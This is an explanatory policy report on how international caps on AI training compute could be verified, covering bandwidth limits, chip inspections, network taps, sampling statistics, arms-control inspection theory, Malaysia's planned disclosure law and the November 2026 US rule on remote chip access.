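An alternative to recognising training is to slow it down by limiting bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. Scher and Thiergart took the idea from Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who in 2024 discussed manufacturing chips in a "fixed set". The chips in a set have fast connections to one another but are hard to network with other chips. For a similar effect in existing data centres, Scher and Thiergart would replace the fast cables between groups of 128 chips with slow ones that inspectors can check.

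The limit on communication has to be high enough for customers' text but too low for gradients. It also has to account for training methods that communicate less. In DiLoCo, for example, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. Scher and Thiergart assumed that groups could combine results 100 times less often and compress what they send 100-fold. They then chose a limit that would slow even this kind of training by a factor of about 100.

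| Traffic for a group of 128 H100s, in each direction | Rate |
|---|---|
| Training that combines gradients at every step | 131 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed limit (1 megabit per second) | 125 KB/s |
| Text for inference | 85 KB/s |

If slow connections between groups of chips cut training to one-hundredth of its normal speed, a run that normally takes a month would take about eight years. But loading Llama 3.1-405B onto a group of chips through such a connection would take about 75 days, so operators would need a fast connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. The verifier would have to supervise those transfers, since they could also carry the results of secret training.

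Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on real hardware. They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers also drafted the treaty with the 16-chip rule. Their cluster had two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 KB per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB per second, below their proposed limit of 1 MB per second.

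Another test used DiLoCo to train a model, combining results only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but it came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, which were easy to detect. This was a basic version of DiLoCo, and nobody tried to spread out the bursts, so the test doesn't show that the limit would stop a more careful evader.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a 100-fold slowdown in training as an example of what reasonable limits would achieve, but they didn't measure it. Their proposed limit is also eight times looser than Scher and Thiergart's. If low-communication training needs 13.1 MB per second, a limit of 1 MB per second would make it only about 13 times slower, so a month-long run would take about a year.

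A simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* suggests a larger effect, at least for small groups. If each group has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the cheapest hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $31 million when the groups communicate at 100 megabits per second, and about $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 groups to thousands, so these figures could be far off. Compression methods are also improving. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, more than the 100-fold that Scher and Thiergart assumed.

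Bandwidth limits also don't prevent training inside a single group. By the conversion used earlier, a group of 128 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about eight months without sending gradients outside the group. Enforcing the strictest cap would therefore require smaller groups, which would make inference less efficient. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, training inside one group would hardly matter, because reaching the cap would take more than 600 years.

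Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype runs on the operator's own computers and would be trivial to deceive. A serious version would need physical equipment, inspections and a search for hidden connections, including radio links. It would also work only at declared sites. Elsewhere, groups of chips could communicate over ordinary internet connections. According to the simulation study, restricting those connections is infeasible because there are too many broadband customers to check.

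MIRI has responded by changing which groups of chips would have to register under its treaty. The original definition relied on computing power and counted chips in different places as one cluster if their connection was faster than 25 gigabits per second or if they were working together. Low-communication training needs far less bandwidth than that, and inspectors who found one small site might not be able to prove that it was working with others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI expects this to nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and to require five times as many sites.

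### When most of the training is inference

Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict in this way. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computation, as the search for moves did in AlphaGo Zero.

Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a developer could exploit this. The developer has 95% of its computing power at declared sites, where it produces attempts, and the other 5% in secret data centres, where it calculates the updates. Even a perfect classifier would raise no alarm, because the declared chips are doing inference. Clymer chose 5% because intelligence agencies might be unable to rule out a hidden share of that size.

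Epoch AI's estimates put China's stock at roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so hiding 5% would mean hiding about 100,000. Those chips alone could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month and would exceed the stricter caps within days. Splitting the work with declared sites would matter more under a looser cap, such as 10^27 FLOP. The hidden chips would need ten months to reach that, but the whole stock could do it in about two weeks if every declared chip produced useful attempts. That assumes the agreement counts the attempts as part of training, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

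Reinforcement learning needs attempts from a recent version of the model, so the developer's secret sites would have to keep sending updated versions to the declared ones. Sending even a 3 GB part of a model over a 100 KB per second connection would take about eight hours, whereas developers now typically update every few minutes. Clymer thinks reinforcement learning can tolerate the delay.

The attempts would also have to get back to the secret sites. If the verifier recomputes a sample of the declared sites' outputs, attempts by an undeclared model will not match. But inference isn't perfectly repeatable, and current prototypes tolerate mismatches in about 1% of outputs, so roughly that share could leave unnoticed. Clymer doubts this would be a serious constraint, since the secret sites could process only the most informative 5% or so anyway. But the post cites an experiment in which performance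 began to fall once training used only a sixteenth of the attempts, or about 6%. Using 1% might slow progress noticeably, though nobody seems to have tested the whole scheme.

Clymer proposes three stricter measures and expects any one of them to defeat the scheme with today's algorithms:

- The verifier could confirm that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation or memory at declared sites, which would leave little room for secret attempts.
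- It could have the servers' memory erased every few minutes, before an updated model had time to arrive.
- It could make re-execution precise enough that less than 0.01% of the output could carry anything undeclared.

Clymer guesses that developers would then need at least a year to find a way around the restrictions, unless AI systems were already speeding up the research. Clymer originally left open whether anyone could put these measures in place quickly, but in a later edit called them feasible at short notice and expected prototypes of some within months.

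One reader objected that re-execution would require a developer to share its model with an adversary. Clymer agreed that this was a big downside, but pointed to research on splitting a model into a small private part and a larger part that is useless without it. Another reader suggested checking that approved models leave too little of the chips' memory free for training. That would make it harder to calculate updates at a declared site, but in Clymer's example they are calculated elsewhere.

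Scher and Thiergart similarly warned in 2024 that bandwidth limits might fail if most of the computing for training shifted to generating data with inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that reinforcement learning and LoRA may escape their limit and leave both to future work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further and doubts that the line between training and inference will remain a reliable basis for rules, partly because models can now gain so much from extra computation during use. To enforce a cap that counts attempts as training, a verifier would have to know which model a declared chip is running and where the model's outputs go, not just that the chip is doing inference.

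## How can a declaration of computing use be checked?

A verifier can check a sample of a prover's declaration with fairly little effort, but showing that the prover left nothing out is much harder. The prover would have to declare its sites, its chips and the work each chip did, because sensors reveal too little about what chips compute. The declaration is accurate if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. A tax auditor has the same problem, since they can compare each payment in the books with a receipt but have no entry to check for cash that was never recorded.

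Most technical proposals focus on checking whether a declaration is accurate. Some also help find unrecorded work at declared sites, but checking those sites cannot rule out the existence of undeclared ones.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how a verifier could check training runs through the chips themselves. Several parts of the design were unsolved, and later proposals are meant to avoid some of its difficulties.

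The design starts with a log on each chip. During training, each chip holds part of the model's parameters in memory. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in software would copy those parameters to the prover's storage and compute a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The verifier can therefore hold the hash without learning the parameters, and the prover can't substitute different parameters later. The copying times have to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could load false parameters just beforehand.

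The prover would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the data in the order it was used, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. At first the verifier would receive only hashes of the transcript. Inspectors would then pick chips at random from an international directory of chip owners, confirm each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. The prover would have to match every hash to a transcript, so one chip with a hash that matched no transcript could expose a whole run.

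To test a transcript, the prover would load it into a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would repeat a few stretches of the training and compare the results with the recorded copies, since repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

The number of chips to inspect depends mainly on how large the run is compared with everything the prover's chips could compute:

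inspections per month = ln(1 − chance of detection) ÷ ln(1 − run's share of capacity × chance of a snapshot)

If a chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of logging at least one in a month. The table applies Shavit's formula to a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, roughly what may exist by the end of 2026, with a 90% chance of detection. It also uses Shavit's assumptions that the violator's chips run at full speed and that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

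| Limit on training runs | Chips to inspect per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 million | 3,800 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 380,000 | 380 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 38,000 | 38 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3,800 | 4 |

For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Using fewer chips for longer would barely help a violator, because inspectors would have more chances to pick each chip. But the table applies only to runs that reach twice the limit. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit isn't incriminating, since the prover might have stopped the run there. The verifier would have to use half of 10^25 FLOP in the formula to get the same chance of catching a run that only just reaches 10^25 FLOP, which would double the number of inspections.

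The most serious unsolved problem is that a prover might forge a transcript that leads to the same parameters as the forbidden run. Researchers had already found ways to fool earlier methods of checking transcripts. In the simplest forgery, the prover claims that the logged parameters are the random numbers from which training started. The verifier could prevent this by requiring every run to start from numbers generated by a known formula. It could also make the prover commit to the training data in advance, but Shavit saw no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data as it learns.

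The scheme would also have to exempt some chips, because many older ones lack the necessary security features and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The guarantee would therefore cover only the chips that the prover allowed the verifier to monitor.

### From chips to cables

Newer designs rely less on the chip, because rival states may never agree that a complicated chip is trustworthy. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuitry, and that this is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, would instead record the traffic on the cables that connect AI servers to the outside. The system would work as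 follows:

1. A network tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of servers and computes hashes of it.
2. The verifier receives the hashes. The prover sees the same signal and can confirm that it contains nothing else. The prover stores the traffic itself, along with a list of what each part of it was.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching traffic to an isolated checking facility inside its own data centre.
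4. At least three sets of computers repeat the work there. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They release a result only if they agree.

The prover has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check. If it can't produce the traffic behind a hash, it fails the check immediately. If rerunning the work gives a different output, the prover may have lied, or there may have been a technical fault.

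Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to tap traffic at the boundary of a whole data centre. Hashing alone isn't enough, because a prover could hide messages in the timing of packets or in their address labels. The device would therefore send packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite the free parts of the labels with random numbers that both sides help generate. Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as fibres fused together to split a signal, which either side can inspect.

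A tap at the data centre's boundary is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving. It doesn't detect the training itself, and ordinary answers to customers could still carry the results out. Checks that re-run the computation usually have to tolerate small rounding differences, which leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could send out 40 megabits per second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

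Exact re-execution would close this gap. Computers round their results after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya argues that the verifier can reproduce the original order if the prover records details such as the chip model, the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the software isn't yet efficient.

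Many of the parts have some precedent, but nobody has built the whole system.

| Part | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying network traffic | Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp its traffic | A tap that rival states could both rely on |
| Removing hidden signals | A reprogrammed network switch that handles 100 gigabits per second | A version with fixed circuits that is harder to sabotage |
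| Exact re-execution | DeepSeek's published software for repeatable inference, and Cankaya's demonstration | Efficient checking on different hardware |
| Isolated checking | Devices for nuclear inspections that release only a yes or no | A facility that can run AI models for several distrustful parties |

Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of their device in software, which processed about 39 megabits per second. This is far slower than a typical link at the edge of a data centre, which carries 100 gigabits per second, but they point out that other companies' software already processes traffic at speeds comparable to the link's. They expect a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

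Training would be harder to monitor than inference, because the verifier would need either a boundary around all the chips in a training run or taps on the much faster connections between them. Cankaya considers it an open question whether those taps are feasible and how much they would cost.

### How many records to check

Because the verifier chooses records at random, it can check a small sample and still have a good chance of catching a lie. If a fraction f of the records is false, each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true one. The chance that k checks catch at least one false record is therefore:

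chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, the verifier needs to check about 3 ÷ f records at random, where f is the fraction of records that are false. If 1% are false, that means about 300 checks, whether there are a million records or a billion.

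Under a compute cap, the fraction of false records, f, depends on how large the forbidden run is compared with the declared work. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month. If it recorded a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP as something else, about 1% of its records would be false, assuming that each record covers the same amount of computation. Three hundred checks would probably catch it. If the same run were hidden in the records of 50 million H100-equivalents, only 0.002% of the records would be false, and the verifier would need about 150,000 checks for the same chance of catching it.

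The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If that happens only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many checks. Hardware faults or software errors can also make true records fail. If 0.1% of true records fail this way, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, with the prover disclosing more at each stage until they can tell a fault from a lie.

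Sampling can't reveal work that left no record. If a prover trains a model and doesn't declare it, the records it does submit may all be true, and sampling will find nothing wrong however many are checked.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

At a known site, the verifier can look for unrecorded work by checking what every chip was doing at every hour. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the prover's records account for only 6.5 million, the other 700,000 are enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP. To rule out such a run, the unaccounted-for share would have to be below about 10%, or below 1% at a site with 100,000 H100s.

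The prover could fill the gap by exaggerating how long its declared work took. Re-execution helps prevent this, because it shows how much computation the work needed. (It also reduces the uncertainty in the estimate from a power meter, but doesn't eliminate it.) But the verifier also has to know how fast the prover's chips could have done the work, because an hour truthfully declared as inference may still include unused computing time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the most efficient way to run a given workload as an open research problem.

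A prover could also hide work by declaring chips idle or broken. To check, a verifier could fill such a chip's memory with random data and then demand randomly chosen pieces of it within a very short time. The prover would have to erase any secret model kept there to make room. Cankaya estimates that filling the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling storage drives would take hours. The deadline must be too short for the prover to fetch the data from another machine, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

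The account also depends on a correct list of chips. Shavit's inspectors would notice if a listed chip had disappeared, because the prover couldn't produce it when asked. Checking the listed chips wouldn't reveal an extra one, so someone would also have to search the building. To check whether whole sites have been left off the list, Harack, Trager and colleagues rely on states' own intelligence in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

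### Why a state might refuse inspectors

A state may refuse this much access even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state isn't cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

They express the first requirement mathematically. If future gains count as much as present ones, a simplified version is:

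(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an unsuccessful attempt. S is the benefit a cheater would lose if the agreement ended, G is the gain from successful arming, and k is the cost of the attempt. The agreement ends if the attempt succeeds or is detected, so the left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

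Suppose λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The expected gain is 7, so τ has to be at least 62.5% to deter cheating. If the inspected state believes that allowing enough access for more than a 50% chance of detection would expose it to attack, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections didn't create this security risk, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because a state could allow more inspections.

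Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Other scholars have blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks object mainly because the inspections states will accept are too weak to reassure them.

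In their account, the conflict is worse when the restricted activity resembles a permitted one and takes place near other secrets. Both conditions apply to a limit on training runs, because forbidden and permitted work can use the same chips, and the servers may hold valuable models and customers' data. A limit on hardware alone should be easier to accept, because an inspector can count chips without learning what they compute.

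Harack and colleagues think better technology could greatly reduce the conflict. They propose a neutral data centre, built and guarded jointly by the parties, where the prover would supply its records and the verifier its tests, and only the results would leave. They also advise states to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors would see less of it. They judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after a few years of serious effort.

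Cankaya's checking facility has the same purpose but is inside the prover's site, so confidential data never has to leave, even in encrypted form. However, a state with many data centres would have many such facilities to protect. Each would need extremely good protection, because Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there.

Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for these facilities. These cryptographic proofs show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. They are slow, but proving only a sample of the computations makes this less of a problem. In one test, a single A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 300 such proofs would take about 67 hours. Current proofs don't exactly reproduce the rounding of AI chips.

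These methods protect data, but most still require people to enter the building to check that no cable bypasses the taps and that nobody has tampered with the servers. Iraq objected partly to what inspectors might learn from being on site, which encryption wouldn't have hidden.

Companies may also have legal grounds to resist their own government. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who could act as verifier and whether the checks would violate privacy or expose trade secrets. They cite the FBI's demand in 2016 that Apple help unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, which left unclear whether the government could have forced Apple to help. Bernabei and colleagues suggest collecting limited information, such as parameter snapshots or whether a run exceeded a threshold,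 but not the training data. Repeating a training run requires that data, so a verifier could respect this limit and still repeat runs only if the data stayed inside an isolated cluster.

### Malaysia's two declarations

Malaysia is planning a much simpler check. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would require data centres to disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import. The law is meant to stop smuggling, not to limit computation. Johari said some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, 55 of which are already operating.

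The government could compare the number of chips an operator declares with the power its site draws. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s, its site should draw about 10 MW. If it draws only 3 MW, many of the chips are probably idle, in storage or gone. If it draws 20 MW, the site may contain chips that the operator didn't declare.

Smaller differences would be hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and Nvidia's newer B200 at 1,000 watts, and that a chip doesn't necessarily draw its rated power in use. Even if every chip did, 7 MW could supply either 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s. If operators had to declare only the number of chips, one that imported 10,000 B200s could re-export 3,000, still declare 10,000, and report a plausible power figure. Johari didn't specify whether operators would have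 to disclose chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites.

The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the plan will require operators to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. Other GPUs use electricity too, so an operator could re-export restricted chips and hide their absence by running unrestricted ones in their place. The operator would also supply both the GPU and electricity figures, so comparing them would be more reliable if officials checked them against customs and utility records.

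The government expects to present the bill to parliament in 2027. Existing law may not be enough to investigate suspicious cases. When reporters asked about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, Johari said he couldn't see which law would apply if the company had bought GPUs for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Twelve days later, The Jakarta Post reported that Malaysian agencies were checking the company. It also quoted Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, as saying that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients and that those who only rent out space may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

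## Do cloud records show who is using the computing power?

Cloud records can show who rented AI chips, how many and for how long, but usually not who is behind the customer or what the chips computed. Much AI development depends on rented hardware, so an inspector could count every chip in a data centre and still not know whose work the chips were doing. The cloud provider, which rents out the chips over the internet, at least has the customer's billing details.

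### What a provider can see

A cloud provider normally has each customer's contract, payment details and record of chip-hours. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) argue that controls based on usage need not reduce customers' privacy, because providers already measure usage for billing. The provider also knows how its network connects the rented chips, which indicates whether they would suit a large training run.

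Chip-hours put an upper limit on a customer's computation even if the provider knows nothing about the work. At an H100's peak speed for 16-bit training, reaching the strictest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, takes about 278,000 chip-hours, or 386 chips running for a month. A customer who rented less than that can't have broken the cap with 16-bit training. For 8-bit training, the threshold is about half as many chip-hours. Most cloud customers are probably far below the threshold, so a verifier could clear them without looking at their code or data if they had no chips elsewhere.

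The records leave more questions unanswered about larger customers. Customers usually install their own software on the rented servers, and the provider doesn't normally see the code or the training data, or know what the work is for. A large bill could therefore be for training or inference. Sensors could help tell the two apart, but they wouldn't show whether the company on the contract was working for someone else.

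### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must check who their customers are before handling their money. Heim and Egan proposed similar know-your-customer checks for cloud providers. A provider would verify the identity of any customer using more than a set amount of computation, look for signs of evasion, and refuse service to organisations that the government considers a security risk. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip seller has little control over a chip after the sale.

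President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, was a partial step towards identifying who uses cloud computing power. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations, if the models could help with cyberattacks. The rules would also have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers.

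Export law covered chip sales before it covered cloud computing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent them abroad.

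Several attempts to close this gap followed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but BIS never enforced it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The same month, a Federal Register rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China required buyers to screen remote users.

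### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a much broader rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects public comments.

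"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed this threshold, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive more than twice that much TPP per year without a licence.

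A provider can't avoid the licence requirement by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if their only link is digital. The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point.

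Anyone who sells chips to a foreign data centre is expected to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. Those checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership, so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule applies even to a customer based outside China if it trains models for a Chinese company.

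If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. This is probably the most useful part of the rule for a verifier, because otherwise a provider with something to hide would do best to keep poor records. The presumption will also count against some honest providers, for instance those that local privacy law prevents from naming their customers. It puts less pressure on a provider that already has all the chips it wants.

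The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates. In the five countries, recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the destination. A verifier could use these reports to track chips.

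Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the trigger have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they face future export restrictions. BIS will decide on licences case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule gives no factors for the decision.

Cloud records don't contain the information needed to check whether a customer qualifies for one exemption. Companies may use any amount of computing power without a licence if they use it only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social media platform. The exemption excludes systems that generate text, images or other new content. Both kinds of system can run on the same chips, so the name on the bill doesn't show which kind a customer is running. Katten also points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by saying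 that existing providers of recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already restricted chips in foreign data centres when a Chinese company was the main user. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

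### How much training fits below the trigger

The trigger limits capacity, while most proposed caps limit the computation in a training run. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP a month. The table shows how long a customer would take to reach the limits in the proposed agreements by renting that many chips, or by renting that many at each of ten unlinked data centres.

| Proposed limit | 758 H100s | 7,580 H100s |
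|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins in the strictest proposal) | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| 10^24 FLOP (strictest ban) | 5–6 weeks | 4 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 year | 5–6 weeks |
| 10^27 FLOP (loosest ban) | 105 years | 10 years |

The trigger is therefore low enough to enforce the loosest caps but too high to enforce the strictest. It is 47 times the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Using 8-bit numbers, a customer could break the strictest ban in less than three weeks.

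The rule applies based on where a customer comes from and wasn't designed as a compute cap, so an American or Japanese company may rent any amount in the same building. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent computing power in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to change this. A verifier of an international cap would need the same records for every large customer, whatever its nationality.

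### How much Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk estimates that rented access to overseas data centres provided about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third, but it has since built a new model of China's total supply, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Chinese companies are renting less. Between January and October, capacity grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents at the sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that probably have Chinese tenants.

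Rented chips matter more for the largest training runs, because they tend to be in bigger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, when counting only computing power that could train the most advanced models. If these chips could all work on a single run, they would reach even the highest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, in less than a month.

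ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and they are particularly weak on who the tenants are. It takes the capacity of overseas sites from Epoch AI's data but has to judge who rents them. Three sites in Johor account for about 94% of the capacity Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, so a mistake about one tenant could change the estimate considerably. DayOne, which runs the two largest of these sites, earns 69% of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a short-form video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DayOne's customer records would presumably show whether that is correct.

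If the customer is ByteDance, much of this computing power might qualify for the recommender exemption. ChinaTalk considers the exemption one of the main ways the rule could fall short, and is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish who used a particular cluster. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk reports that it was once due to rent 68.4 MW of data-centre capacity in Malaysia from another company, Bridge. That would support up to about 68,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in six or seven weeks. Bridge's records would have named Megaspeed as the tenant, but not necessarily Megaspeed's customers. Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation in the US, denies breaking export controls.

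The public evidence about Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, is thinner. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips. He attributed this allegation to a White House statement from earlier in the autumn, and didn't say how many servers Moonshot used or who supplied them. Four full racks of GB300 chips are enough to exceed the new trigger, so renting a large cluster of them would now require a licence.

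### Customers that the records miss

An intermediary can hide a customer of any size. Suppose a Chinese developer rents from a Singapore company, which rents from a data centre in Malaysia. The November rule covers this arrangement, since it applies to indirect access. But the chip seller has to rely on what the data centre learned about the Singapore company, and the data centre on what that company disclosed about its owners and clients, so one false answer can make the whole cluster look legitimate. Ownership is also harder to trace in some countries, such as Brazil, which Fedasiuk says has less stringent rules on disclosing who operates a business.

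A customer can also split its work among providers that don't share records. If each provider reports only customers that reach 10^25 FLOP, a customer using ten providers could use almost 10^26 FLOP without appearing in any report. Heim and Egan call this "structuring", the banking term for splitting a large payment to avoid reporting rules. The November rule's definition of linked data centres might cover some of these arrangements, but a provider can't count capacity its customer has rented from a competitor if it doesn't know about it.

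Splitting an ordinary training run slows it down, but low-communication methods reduce the delay, and reinforcement learning is even easier to split. A company could also run its customer service on one provider's chips to free its other chips for training, so even small contracts for harmless work can contribute to a violation.

A company that owns its chips may have no outside cloud provider to record how it uses them. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power rent out some of it, but they also train their own models. When Google trains a model on its own chips, any usage records come from Google itself, so a verifier has to check them like any other declaration by a company under inspection.

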